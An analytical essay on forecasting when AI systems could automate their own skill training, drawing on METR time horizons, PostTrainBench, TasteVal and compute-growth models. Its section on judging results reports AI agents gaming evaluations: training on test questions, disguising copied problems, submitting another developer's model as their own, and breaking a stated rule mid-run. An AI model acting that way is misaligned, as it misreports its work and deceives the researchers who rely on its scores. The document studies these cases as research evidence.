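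The line can be at a very different level outside software. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, partly because the models saw the screen poorly. The METR author puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Naam finds a gap of similar size within AI research. He compares horizons converted from ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. For the same models at 80% success, the internal horizons are only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and the converted ones are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply, which threatens the forecast more than the gap does. But growth would look slow if staff gave the agents harder work as they improved, and four months at one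 company is a short record.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

Greenblatt set his threshold at 80% reliability, which METR measures less directly than 50%. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, and failures on easy tasks make that curve shallow, so it reaches 80% at too short a task length and 50% at too long a one. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

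Across a range of reasonable curves, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. The curve that best predicted results on unseen tasks gave every model the same steepness. After METR corrected for noise in the task lengths, the curves agreed much more closely, giving 50% horizons of roughly seven to eight hours and 80% horizons of 74 to 90 minutes.

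That makes the 50% horizon five or six times the 80% horizon, close to GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 and far from the 14 in Opus 4.6's first published figures. If the lower ratio holds for the newest models, their 80% horizon is about five hours, at the top of the range used earlier. That favours the July 2027 date for Greenblatt's threshold, unless noise has inflated the 27 hours too.

Nobody can measure horizons at much higher reliability with the current tasks. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 varied tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. When mistakes would be serious and the work is hard to check, as with some work on training environments, AI may need to succeed at least 98% of the time before it is worth handing the work over.

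### Several curves through the same points

Even perfectly measured horizons would fit more than one curve. The timeline model behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, is a good example because a computational physicist reviewed its code in mid-2025 and published a long critique.

In one version of the model, the horizon first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The horizon therefore became infinite after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon or the threshold. When a reader reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date for a "superhuman coder" was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

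The physicist then fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. In the first, each doubling took about 8% less time than the last. In the second, the rate of doubling rose steadily but never became infinite. Both curves fitted the points almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

The critique also listed six ways to continue the line and worked out when each would reach the two thresholds that the forecasters had chosen for a superhuman coder:

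| How the 80% horizon continues from 2025 | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s curve, including speed-ups from AI | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Straight line at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Rate of doubling rises steadily | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Straight line at the 2019–25 rate | 2031 | 2035 |
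| Growth stops at ten hours | Never | Never |

The physicist endorsed none of these. The three mid-2026 dates have passed without a superhuman coder, but the other dates still cover a wide range. With the steepest curves, the choice of threshold hardly changes the date, because the curves reach all the thresholds at nearly the same time. With the straight lines, raising the threshold from 1.5 months to ten years moves the date two to four years later.

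Another way to test a model's shape is to run it backwards. *AI 2027*'s equations implied that AI research was moving 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated the gain from AI tools at 3% to 30%. The AI Futures Project corrected several mistakes and paid the critic $500. It maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and it challenged others to do better. A commenter on the critique asked which models people should base their decisions on instead. The question is fair, because anyone who plans ahead relies on some curve, even a vague one. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, based largely on measures other than this curve.

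The critique's argument against extra parameters still holds, because with so few data points, each added parameter lets the forecaster's prior opinion determine the date. METR keeps to a straight line on the logarithmic axis for a related reason. It sees no slowdown in the data, and if it fitted a curve that levels off, small changes in the data could move the ceiling almost anywhere.

### How far the date moves

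With a straight line, the effect of a wrong threshold is easy to calculate. Starting from a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, the waits are:

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Wait if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months |
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
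| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34 months | 67 months |

A working year is 12 times as long as a working month, but at the recent pace the trend reaches a year-long horizon only 13 months after a month-long one. At the older pace, with horizons doubling every seven months, the gap is 25 months. A forecaster who is unsure which of these horizons automated skill training needs can therefore still give a useful estimate of the date, if the slope holds.

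The measurement problems translate into delays in the same way. Each row below shows how much later a fixed threshold would arrive if the horizon that matters were shorter than the published one by the factor given:

| Change in what the horizon measures | Factor | Delay at a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for noise in task lengths (Opus 4.6) | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1 to 3 months |
| Leaving out public tasks (Opus 4.6) | 1.7 | 3 months |
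| Timing people who know the code | 5 to 18 | 8 to 15 months |
| Requiring 80% success instead of 50% | 5 to 14 | 8 to 14 months |
| Using AI companies' internal work, at 80% success | 33 to 41 | 18 to 19 months |
| Using computer tasks that depend on vision | 40 to 100 | 19 to 24 months |

The rows overlap, so the delays can't be added up. For instance, messy internal work is presumably also work that experienced employees do better than newcomers. The table also assumes a fixed slope, which errors that grow with task length would change. Still, even a hundredfold error delays the date by two years, which is less than the gap between the dates that the two doubling times give for a threshold of ten working years.

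These limits apply only if the missing ability corresponds to some point on the axis. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of a pocket calculator, which multiplies large numbers correctly until the result no longer fits on the display, regardless of how long a person would need. Judged on multiplication alone, the calculator would have a long horizon. A bigger display would lengthen that horizon without bringing the calculator any closer to working out which numbers somebody needs to multiply.

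Automated skill training requires a model to notice which skill it is missing and judge whether the training worked, and it is unclear whether models can do either. If they get better at both as their time horizons grow, then some horizon, measured in hours, marks the threshold, and a poor guess at it shifts the predicted date by months. Otherwise no threshold is correct, and raising it tenfold to be cautious would give a later date that still doesn't predict when models could train their own skills.

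Even within programming, human working time does not reliably predict difficulty for models. METR's reply to critics cites SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance software jobs on which OpenAI tested its models. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer would spend on it, yet price did not correlate with the models' success, and the reply's author did not know why. Working time might also fail to predict how well models build training environments. Testing this would require timing people on many such jobs and checking whether models fail more often on the longer ones.

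## How much of their own skill training AI systems can do now

In several experiments from 2026, AI systems trained other models, designed tests or planned research. These experiments help show whether a model can notice which skill it lacks and tell when training has supplied it, which time horizons can't establish. The systems could already run a small training job from start to finish, but they were worse at choosing what to train and deciding whether the training had worked.

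### Finding the missing skill

People had already chosen the skill in almost all of these experiments. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a small language model and told them which test to improve it on. The agents had to find the model's weaknesses themselves.

Some AI systems were good at diagnosing a model's failures. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was training a model in function calling, which means writing a correct command for another program to carry out. It went through the model's wrong answers by question number and generated training examples aimed at those failures. Rank and colleagues counted this as cheating because the questions came from the final test. The same procedure would have been a sensible way to diagnose failures on a set of practice questions.

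So an agent can find a gap that an existing test reveals. It is harder to notice a skill that nobody has written a test for, as the biologist in Patel's story did. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, and the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. The same model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests.

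In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, so people still choose the work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that AI cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from an Epoch AI test called InnovationEval.

### Writing the tasks and the checker

As part of its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation is close to building an RL environment, since both require tasks, a setting and a way to score attempts. The main difference is that an environment has to improve the model trained in it, rather than give people information they want.

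According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being one its staff would choose to run. Usefulness matters more for skill training, because a company has to use the environments it builds. But the ratings improved, and Kinniment and colleagues also found models getting better at other work that is hard to score.

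The models seem to lack a sense of which questions are worth asking and which measurements would answer them. Ignorance of the field probably didn't hold the designs back, since models have good knowledge of AI research.

Good tasks also take people a long time to make. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimate that they spent 30 hours designing and building each task in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of skill at planning experiments. That is close to the 24 hours of work Greenblatt guessed for a new class of environments. They reviewed trial runs for wrong scores, and both people and AI systems tried to cheat the scoring. A person then solved each task to make sure it was possible. AI systems already help look for ways to cheat the scoring, while people decide what the task should be.

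In one variation, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score that models normally saw for each attempt at improving something. The models knew only that a score existed, so they had to work out for themselves what counted as progress, as people do when they build an environment for a neglected skill.

The models built their own tests in almost every run. Claude Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the real score poorly. Without a checker, Opus 5.0 used its experiments less efficiently, falling from 1.12 to 0.54 relative to human experts who could see their scores. Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. Opus 5.0 without a checker was still far more efficient than Opus 4.5 with one.

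### Running the training

*PostTrainBench* is the fullest test of this job. Agents trained four models, each with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and each model was paired with each of seven tests, for 28 combinations in all. For each pair, an agent had ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and internet access. It got no starter code or training data, and could use any method as long as it trained the model it was given and kept the test questions out of the training data.

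In one run, Opus 4.5 had to teach a model from Google's Gemma family to write short Python functions. It measured the model's starting score, which was zero, then searched for data and wrote a filter to remove anything resembling the test. Its first training attempt, on about 203,000 examples, ran out of time after nearly six hours, when it was 38% finished. Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples and tried again. After it tracked down a missing file that had stopped the trained model from loading, the model scored 28.7%. A last attempt on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The whole job took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Opus fees.

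Opus 4.6 had the highest average of the agents. Here are its results, averaged over the four small models, next to those of the official versions that the models' developers had trained:

| Test | Untrained model | Untrained model with worked examples in the prompt | Model trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School arithmetic | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
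| Short Python functions | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Medical dialogue | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The weights make each test count by the share of the gap between the untrained and official models that the agent closes. On average, Opus 4.6 closed 36% of it. Much of that gain was possible without training, because untrained models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt fix this. Compared with models prompted this way, the models Opus 4.6 trained did much better at function calling and slightly worse on the other six tests taken together. Their 25.5% in science is about what a model would get by guessing among four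 options.

In narrow cases, the agents beat the professionals. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained one Gemma model to score 89% in function calling, while Google's own version scored 67%. But Google was training a general assistant, whereas the agent could sacrifice the model's other skills to do well on one test. The agent's task resembles adding a single skill, but a company also has to keep the skills the model already has.

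The agents hardly used reinforcement learning, the method that builds new deep skills. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, usually with data that other people had published. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning with a checker, Sonnet 4.6 in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. They always did this after fine-tuning, and their checkers only compared the final answer with a known one. Ten hours on one chip allows little such training, so the low scores in competition mathematics don't show that an agent with more compute would fail.

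Many agents also stopped early, often finishing in less than ten hours when Rank and colleagues allowed 20. Part of the problem seems to be that agents lack know-how that people can write down. *AutoTrainess* (2026) packages human experience of planning, preparing data, training and evaluation as instructions and tools that an agent can reuse. Agents with this package consistently did better on *PostTrainBench* than agents with only a command line, and each part of the package helped. The improvement is useful to a company, but some of the expertise behind it came from people.

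Those scores also date from early 2026, and newer models are much stronger at related work. METR (2026) found in September that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this finding mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit METR's text. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

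Newer models also make people faster at this job. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, and it compared two AI models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be larger.

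### Judging the result, and cheating

A company that lets agents train its models has to trust the scores the agents report. Rank and colleagues used another language model to audit the agents' code and data. When it found cheating, the researchers gave that run the untrained model's score.

Some agents loaded the test questions and trained on them. MiniMax M2.5 repeated a set of 448 science questions ten times in order to overfit to the test, according to a comment in the code. Others copied test questions into data they labelled synthetic. Opus 4.6 once copied programming problems and changed only the function names. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 handed in the developer's finished model as its own work.

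Not every case looked deliberate. The function-calling test is stored on a public website in a folder named "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly mistook it for training data. The same agent noted a rule against using a paid OpenAI service to generate examples, but broke it about four and a half hours later, after several failed runs. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of the agent's working context by then.

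Opus 4.6 had the highest score but also the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. The results only weakly support Rank and colleagues' conclusion that cheating rises with capability, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no violations.

In TasteVal, which tested later models, an AI auditor found no cheating in any final submission from the four leading models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this partly to their careful instructions and task design. However, the auditor was based on Opus 5.5, and people checked only the cases it flagged, so they would not have found any cheating it missed.

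An agent can also make an honest mistake about whether training helped. Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, so a small improvement may be luck. The best human experts in TasteVal measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. An agent that rarely repeats experiments will sometimes give the next model training that has no effect.

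### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI's November figures come from real work at an AI company. The company estimates that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference code, which runs a trained model to produce output.

Both kinds of work belong to the fifth job, running the training. An agent watching a run can notice a crash or a falling score, and it usually has logs and past examples to compare with. Inference code matters to RLVR because the model produces output in every practice attempt. But a company doesn't have to rewrite that code for each new skill, so the 25% is better evidence about the difficulty of changing how training works than about the difficulty of adding one more skill by the usual method.

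These tasks are much shorter than the ones in METR's headline result. Naam put OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at about 12 minutes. That figure and a 46% success rate at around three hours fit on the same S-shaped curve, which gives a 50% horizon of about two hours, compared with METR's 27 hours. The messiness of real work probably explains much of the difference. Some of the tasks may also be impossible for anyone.

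The definition of a research intern includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI system that fails at half of the three-hour tasks can meet this definition only because the intern works under direction. A researcher can restart the agent, correct it or split the job into parts, so a failed attempt wastes some compute and a little of the researcher's attention. Automated skill training would have to work with far less of this help.

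### What TasteVal found about planning experiments

Adding a skill requires deciding what to try next after each training run. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability separately from programming by dividing the work between two agents. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes experiments and interprets the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. For each of the eight tasks, the agents have 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours overall.

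They keep the tasks secret but published one that they decided not to use. In it, the Researcher chooses training text for a very small language model from a large pool of uncleaned web pages in nine languages. German has 1.2 billion tokens and Zulu only 12 million, yet all the languages count equally in the score. The Researcher must decide how to filter out spam, how often to repeat the scarce Zulu pages and what order to present the text in.

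The comparison group was 24 people who had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task with the same coding agent and budgets, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

The main measure is how much computing a Researcher needs to reach a given score. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, while GPT-4's was 0.03. The average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's salary.

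The compute-efficiency multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The quality of the final result doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear break. The two trends are compatible because progress slows during a run, so a model that ends only slightly above the expert may have passed the expert's final score halfway through, which gives it a multiplier of 2. Compute efficiency is the right measure for a company whose chips are always busy, but the trend in final quality is more informative for a company that wants the best possible result.

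Longer thinking may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments instead of waiting, it began to write down predicted results and conditions for abandoning a run. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high, at 53% higher cost, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no gain.

The models succeeded by combining and adjusting known methods. Fable 5.0 classified 540 of the final submissions and about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, and found none with a part that was new to the research literature. But the human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so the test doesn't show that people have an ability here that models lack. Building environments is mostly routine work and may rarely need inventions.

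### What faster-improving taste does to forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate into two existing forecasting models. The first is the AI Futures Model with the settings Kokotajlo used in August 2026, which include the assumption that research taste doubles about every 8 points on the ECI. TasteVal gives a doubling every 4.6 points.

| Result of the AI Futures Model | August settings | With TasteVal's rate |
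|---|---|---|
| Chance that better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed faster than the last | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of artificial superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The second model comes from an economic analysis by Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could keep speeding up algorithmic progress by itself. For that to happen, the natural log of research effort would have to rise by more than about 0.154 with each ECI point. They estimated a rise of about 0.09, which is too little, but they left out research taste. A doubling of research taste every 4.6 ECI points adds 0.151 (ln 2 / 4.6) times the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI.

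With this addition, progress sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, if AI does all the research. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. TasteVal is therefore more informative about what happens after automation than about when automation arrives.

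Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. They assume that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, improve just as quickly. Anyone adding a skill has to make that choice first, and METR's evaluation-design results suggest that models are weaker at it. The tasks also run on a single chip and have clear scores, while companies run many large experiments at once.

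### Whether teaching a skill requires having it

These results bear on a dispute between Nesov and another LessWrong commenter. Nesov expects AI systems that can set up their own training to go on to acquire other skills. The commenter agrees that setting up an environment is a narrow skill for someone who already knows the subject, but argues that most subjects have no simple measure of success that captures everything important. Without one, whoever builds the environment has to understand the details. The commenter mainly doubts whether an AI system could build a curriculum in a subject where neither it nor the system it is teaching has much experience.

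The commenter divides the work of fixing training problems in the same way. Some of it is general, such as noticing that a run has become unstable or knowing the common software pitfalls. The rest requires knowledge of the subject. For example, a medical model might learn to score well by exploiting a quirk of its training environment, and only someone who knows medicine would see that the trick will fail with real patients.

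Nesov answers that posing a problem takes less expertise than solving it. In his textbook example, the system's expertise grows with the curriculum, so the system doesn't need all of that expertise at the start.

An agent can find tasks of suitable difficulty without expertise by having the model try each one many times and counting the successes. Designing the check that decides what counts as a success does take expertise, because whatever the model learns from a faulty check carries over into the next round of tasks.

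Nesov's account fits skills where a correct answer is easy to recognise, such as function calling, where a program can check a command without information about its purpose. The results in *PostTrainBench* follow this pattern at the extremes, with Opus 4.6 closing 89% of the gap to the official models in function calling and 9% in creative writing. Competition mathematics doesn't fit the pattern. The agent closed only 12% of the gap even though the answers are easy to check, so compute is the more likely obstacle there.

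The commenter's account is a better fit for medical advice, reading microscope slides and judging prose. It also fits skills where checking an attempt is about as hard as making one. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with that weakness could set itself many philosophy exercises and learn little, because it could not tell which of its attempts were good.

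METR's evaluation-design test counts against both accounts. The models knew the subject, so the commenter's explanation doesn't account for the result, and they did badly at posing the problem, which Nesov regards as the easier half. Choosing tasks worth practising may be a separate skill. Training might improve it too, since testing on new problems can show whether the chosen tasks helped.

The commenter found Nesov's reply plausible but added that compute would limit such a process, particularly if models still need far more practice than people. Even Nesov's billion tasks would run out if each new subject took tens of millions. The first system to learn a skill would also cost much more to train than later ones, which could copy the skill from it or hand the work over to it. The commenter therefore thinks the likely outcome is a collection of specialised systems, and expects the leading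 models to be able to become good at any one skill but not at all of them.

That would still count as automated skill training if AI systems named the skills. If people had to name them, which is the first of the six jobs, AI could do only the other five.

### Records too short for a trend

A forecaster would prefer to extend one of these measures instead of a time horizon, since they are closer to the milestone. The records are short:

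| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal*, efficiency in using experiments | Since December 2025 | Doubles every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) |
| *TasteVal*, quality of the final result | 2023 to 2026 | Doubles every 14.6 months (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8) |
| OpenAI's agents, two-to-four-hour tasks | March to October 2026 | 23% to 46% |
| *PostTrainBench*, Claude models | September 2025 to February 2026 | 9.9% to 23.2% |
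| METR's evaluation design | About a year | "Clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" |

Only TasteVal has enough models over enough years to fit a trend line. Its fast trend is less than a year old, and nobody knows how large a multiplier a system would need to train its own skills. Opus 5.5 already exceeds the best human experts on this measure, but people still direct the work.

On the kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses, the rise in OpenAI's figures from 23% to 46% in seven months means that the horizon doubled about every three or four months, close to METR's 3.6. At that pace, the agents would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks around August 2027, and at 80% of 24-hour tasks between about May and August 2028. The 2028 dates are later than the June to December 2027 range projected from METR's horizons for Greenblatt's threshold, because the agents start from a much lower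 level on real work. But this projection uses only two data points, and the tasks may have changed between them as researchers learned which ones to give the agents. Naam also found slow growth at OpenAI from June to October, so the seven-month average may overstate the current pace.

Scores on *PostTrainBench* have risen with each new Anthropic model but shown no trend across OpenAI's. Three successive Anthropic models scored 9.9%, 17.1% and 23.2%, while four OpenAI models, from GPT-5.1 Codex Max to GPT-5.4, scored 19.7%, 21.4%, 17.8% and 20.2%. Rank and colleagues expect reaching about 30% to be fairly easy, since teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers is enough. Getting past the official models' 51% would probably take distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods, so the early rate of progress is a poor guide to the later rate.

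Of these measures, METR's evaluation-design test is the closest to building environments, but it has produced only two verbal ratings. A longer record would need many designs, including new ones from every generation of models, scored by people who agree on what makes a design useful. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November results, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check.

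## Whether the growth behind the trend will slow or feed on itself

The trend line for time horizons stays straight only while whatever drives it keeps growing at the same rate. Some forecasters expect companies to run short of money and chips around 2029, which would flatten the line. Others expect AI systems to supply so much research labour that the line bends upwards. Their forecasts can be compared because both groups divide progress into the same parts.

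### Where the growth comes from

A model's capability depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from software, meaning better algorithms and data. Software gains come from research effort, and research effort combines labour, human or AI, with compute for experiments. In growth rates, measured as changes in logarithms, this becomes:

horizon growth = γ × (training compute growth + software growth)

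software growth = r × (a × labour growth + (1 − a) × experiment compute growth)

Here γ is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, r is the return to research effort, and a is the weight of labour in that effort.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates γ at about 0.45. At that value, doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the effective compute. If compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold and the horizon 3.3-fold, which matches METR's original seven-month doubling time. The match is partly circular because the paper derives the 3.5 from METR's trend, but an earlier estimate of software growth from pretraining data was similar, at about threefold.

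The recent pace is much harder to explain this way. Effective compute would have to grow about 160-fold in a year for the horizon to grow tenfold at the same γ. With compute growing fourfold, software would have to supply the other factor of 40, and the highest published estimate for software is about 10. So either software progress has become much faster since 2024, or a given increase in effective compute now lengthens the horizon more than it used to.

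### A model that ties horizons to compute

Whitfill and colleagues simplify the scheme by setting a to zero, so that experiment compute alone determines software progress. They also assume that experiments and training runs take constant shares of a company's research compute. Every term on the right-hand side is then proportional to the growth of that compute, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too.

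This only works if γ stays constant. They tested whether it does on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share a training method. When plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes, the horizons in each family formed a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and the two slopes were similar. However, many of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the lines flattened a little at the top.

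For future compute they used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, on which growth slows from about 2028. The delays, compared with extending the old trend, are long:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-week horizon at 50%, if γ falls as models grow | 7 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% | 7 years |

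Higher milestones slip further because the horizon has to cover more of the distance after compute growth has slowed.

Progress has been faster than the dates in this table imply. Even the line without a slowdown, which starts from GPT-5 and doubles every seven months, would have reached 27 hours only in September 2027, but METR reported that figure in November 2026. At the recent pace, the 50% horizon would pass a working month in August 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The proportionality rule could still hold for later milestones.

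The paper acknowledges that leaving out labour also rules out any feedback from AI systems doing research. In a variant that gives labour two-thirds of the weight, with r at 0.95 and staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because labour still grows slowly in the variant. On the same figures, if compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to make up the difference. No company hires that fast, but AI might supply that growth for a while. Cotra estimates that it has already multiplied research labour at Anthropic four- to ninefold, though it would have to do so again every year.

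### Why compute growth might slow around 2029

Nesov's forecast, in *Slowdown After 2028*, from 2025, starts with the price of the largest systems that companies use to train a model.

| Year | Training system | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | On trend | $140 billion |
| 2030 | On trend | $770 billion |

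Between 2022 and 2026, the compute of these systems grew about 3.55-fold a year. Most of that came from spending, which rose 2.35-fold a year, and the rest from chips that did more computation per dollar. Nesov thought spending $140 billion was borderline and $770 billion out of reach unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as chips improve, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth he expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years.

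Chip supply is a separate limit. One reader of the forecast expected companies to reach the capacity of chip factories around 2028, however much money they had. Another calculated growth from factory output and chip design instead of budgets, and got about 1.56-fold a year for the slow period. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds construction time as another limit, giving about two years for a major factory upgrade and four to five years for Meta's 1.5-gigawatt Hyperion data centre.

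Recent figures make money look like less of a constraint than it did in 2025. On Todd's figures, the leading companies' combined revenue was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026, while the trend in training systems requires spending to rise only 2.35-fold a year. In the comments on *Sparks of RSI?*, Nesov now thought it more likely than he had before that a single company would reach $100 billion in revenue before 2030, and he considered even a trillion by 2030 to 2032 plausible. He also expected two to four times more compute per gigawatt than he had before, because Nvidia's Rubin chips are built for FP8, a faster but less precise number format. A two-gigawatt system could then do the work he had thought would need five gigawatts.

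Chip supply looks like a tighter limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. But Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2023, and the total stock can't keep growing faster than the additions to it for long. Unless the additions speed up, the stock's growth will slow towards 2.5-fold a year well before 2029. One company can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of the chips. Local opposition also slows growth, and it stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

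Progress would not slow as soon as compute growth did, because companies take time to learn to use new chips well and would adapt to having fewer new ones. The reader who raised factory capacity guessed that if compute and hiring froze, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its pace. A slowdown in 2029 would then not become obvious until 2031 or 2032.

### Reinforcement learning as a one-off boost

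Another argument for a slowdown is that the fast trend since 2024 was temporary from the start. This argument depends on how much capability reinforcement learning (RL) adds to AI systems. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, estimated this in October 2025.

OpenAI published two charts of scores on a mathematics contest for o1, its first reasoning model. In the first, letting the model think for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. In the second, giving it 100 times as much RL training raised its score from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times the compute. A tenfold increase in RL therefore helps about as much as letting the model think for three times as long. Ord also estimated, more roughly, that using RL to match the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute, would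 take a million times as much RL compute.

RL was a bargain anyway, because companies began with so little of it. Each tenfold increase cost almost nothing until RL compute approached the amount spent on pretraining:

| RL compute, with pretraining as 1 | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
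| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached the third row by July 2025. Each step beyond that row requires nearly the full factor of ten.

*METR Time Horizons* uses this kind of reasoning to forecast that horizons would return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable part of compute budgets. The gains already made would remain. After two years at the faster pace, horizons would be about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, putting them two years ahead of the old trend.

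Nearly half of that window has passed, and METR's November figure for the doubling time is still 3.6 months. The 80% horizons, which matter more for Greenblatt's threshold, doubled every four and a half months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. That is slower than the 50% trend but still much faster than the old seven months, though one commenter saw an early return to the old slope. Ord's slope came from one contest and the first generation of methods. Better tasks and checkers would let models learn more from the same compute, and both have drawn heavy investment. Ord's cost table is simple arithmetic and still applies, so companies that want to keep the pace must now spend more on chips or find improvements in software.

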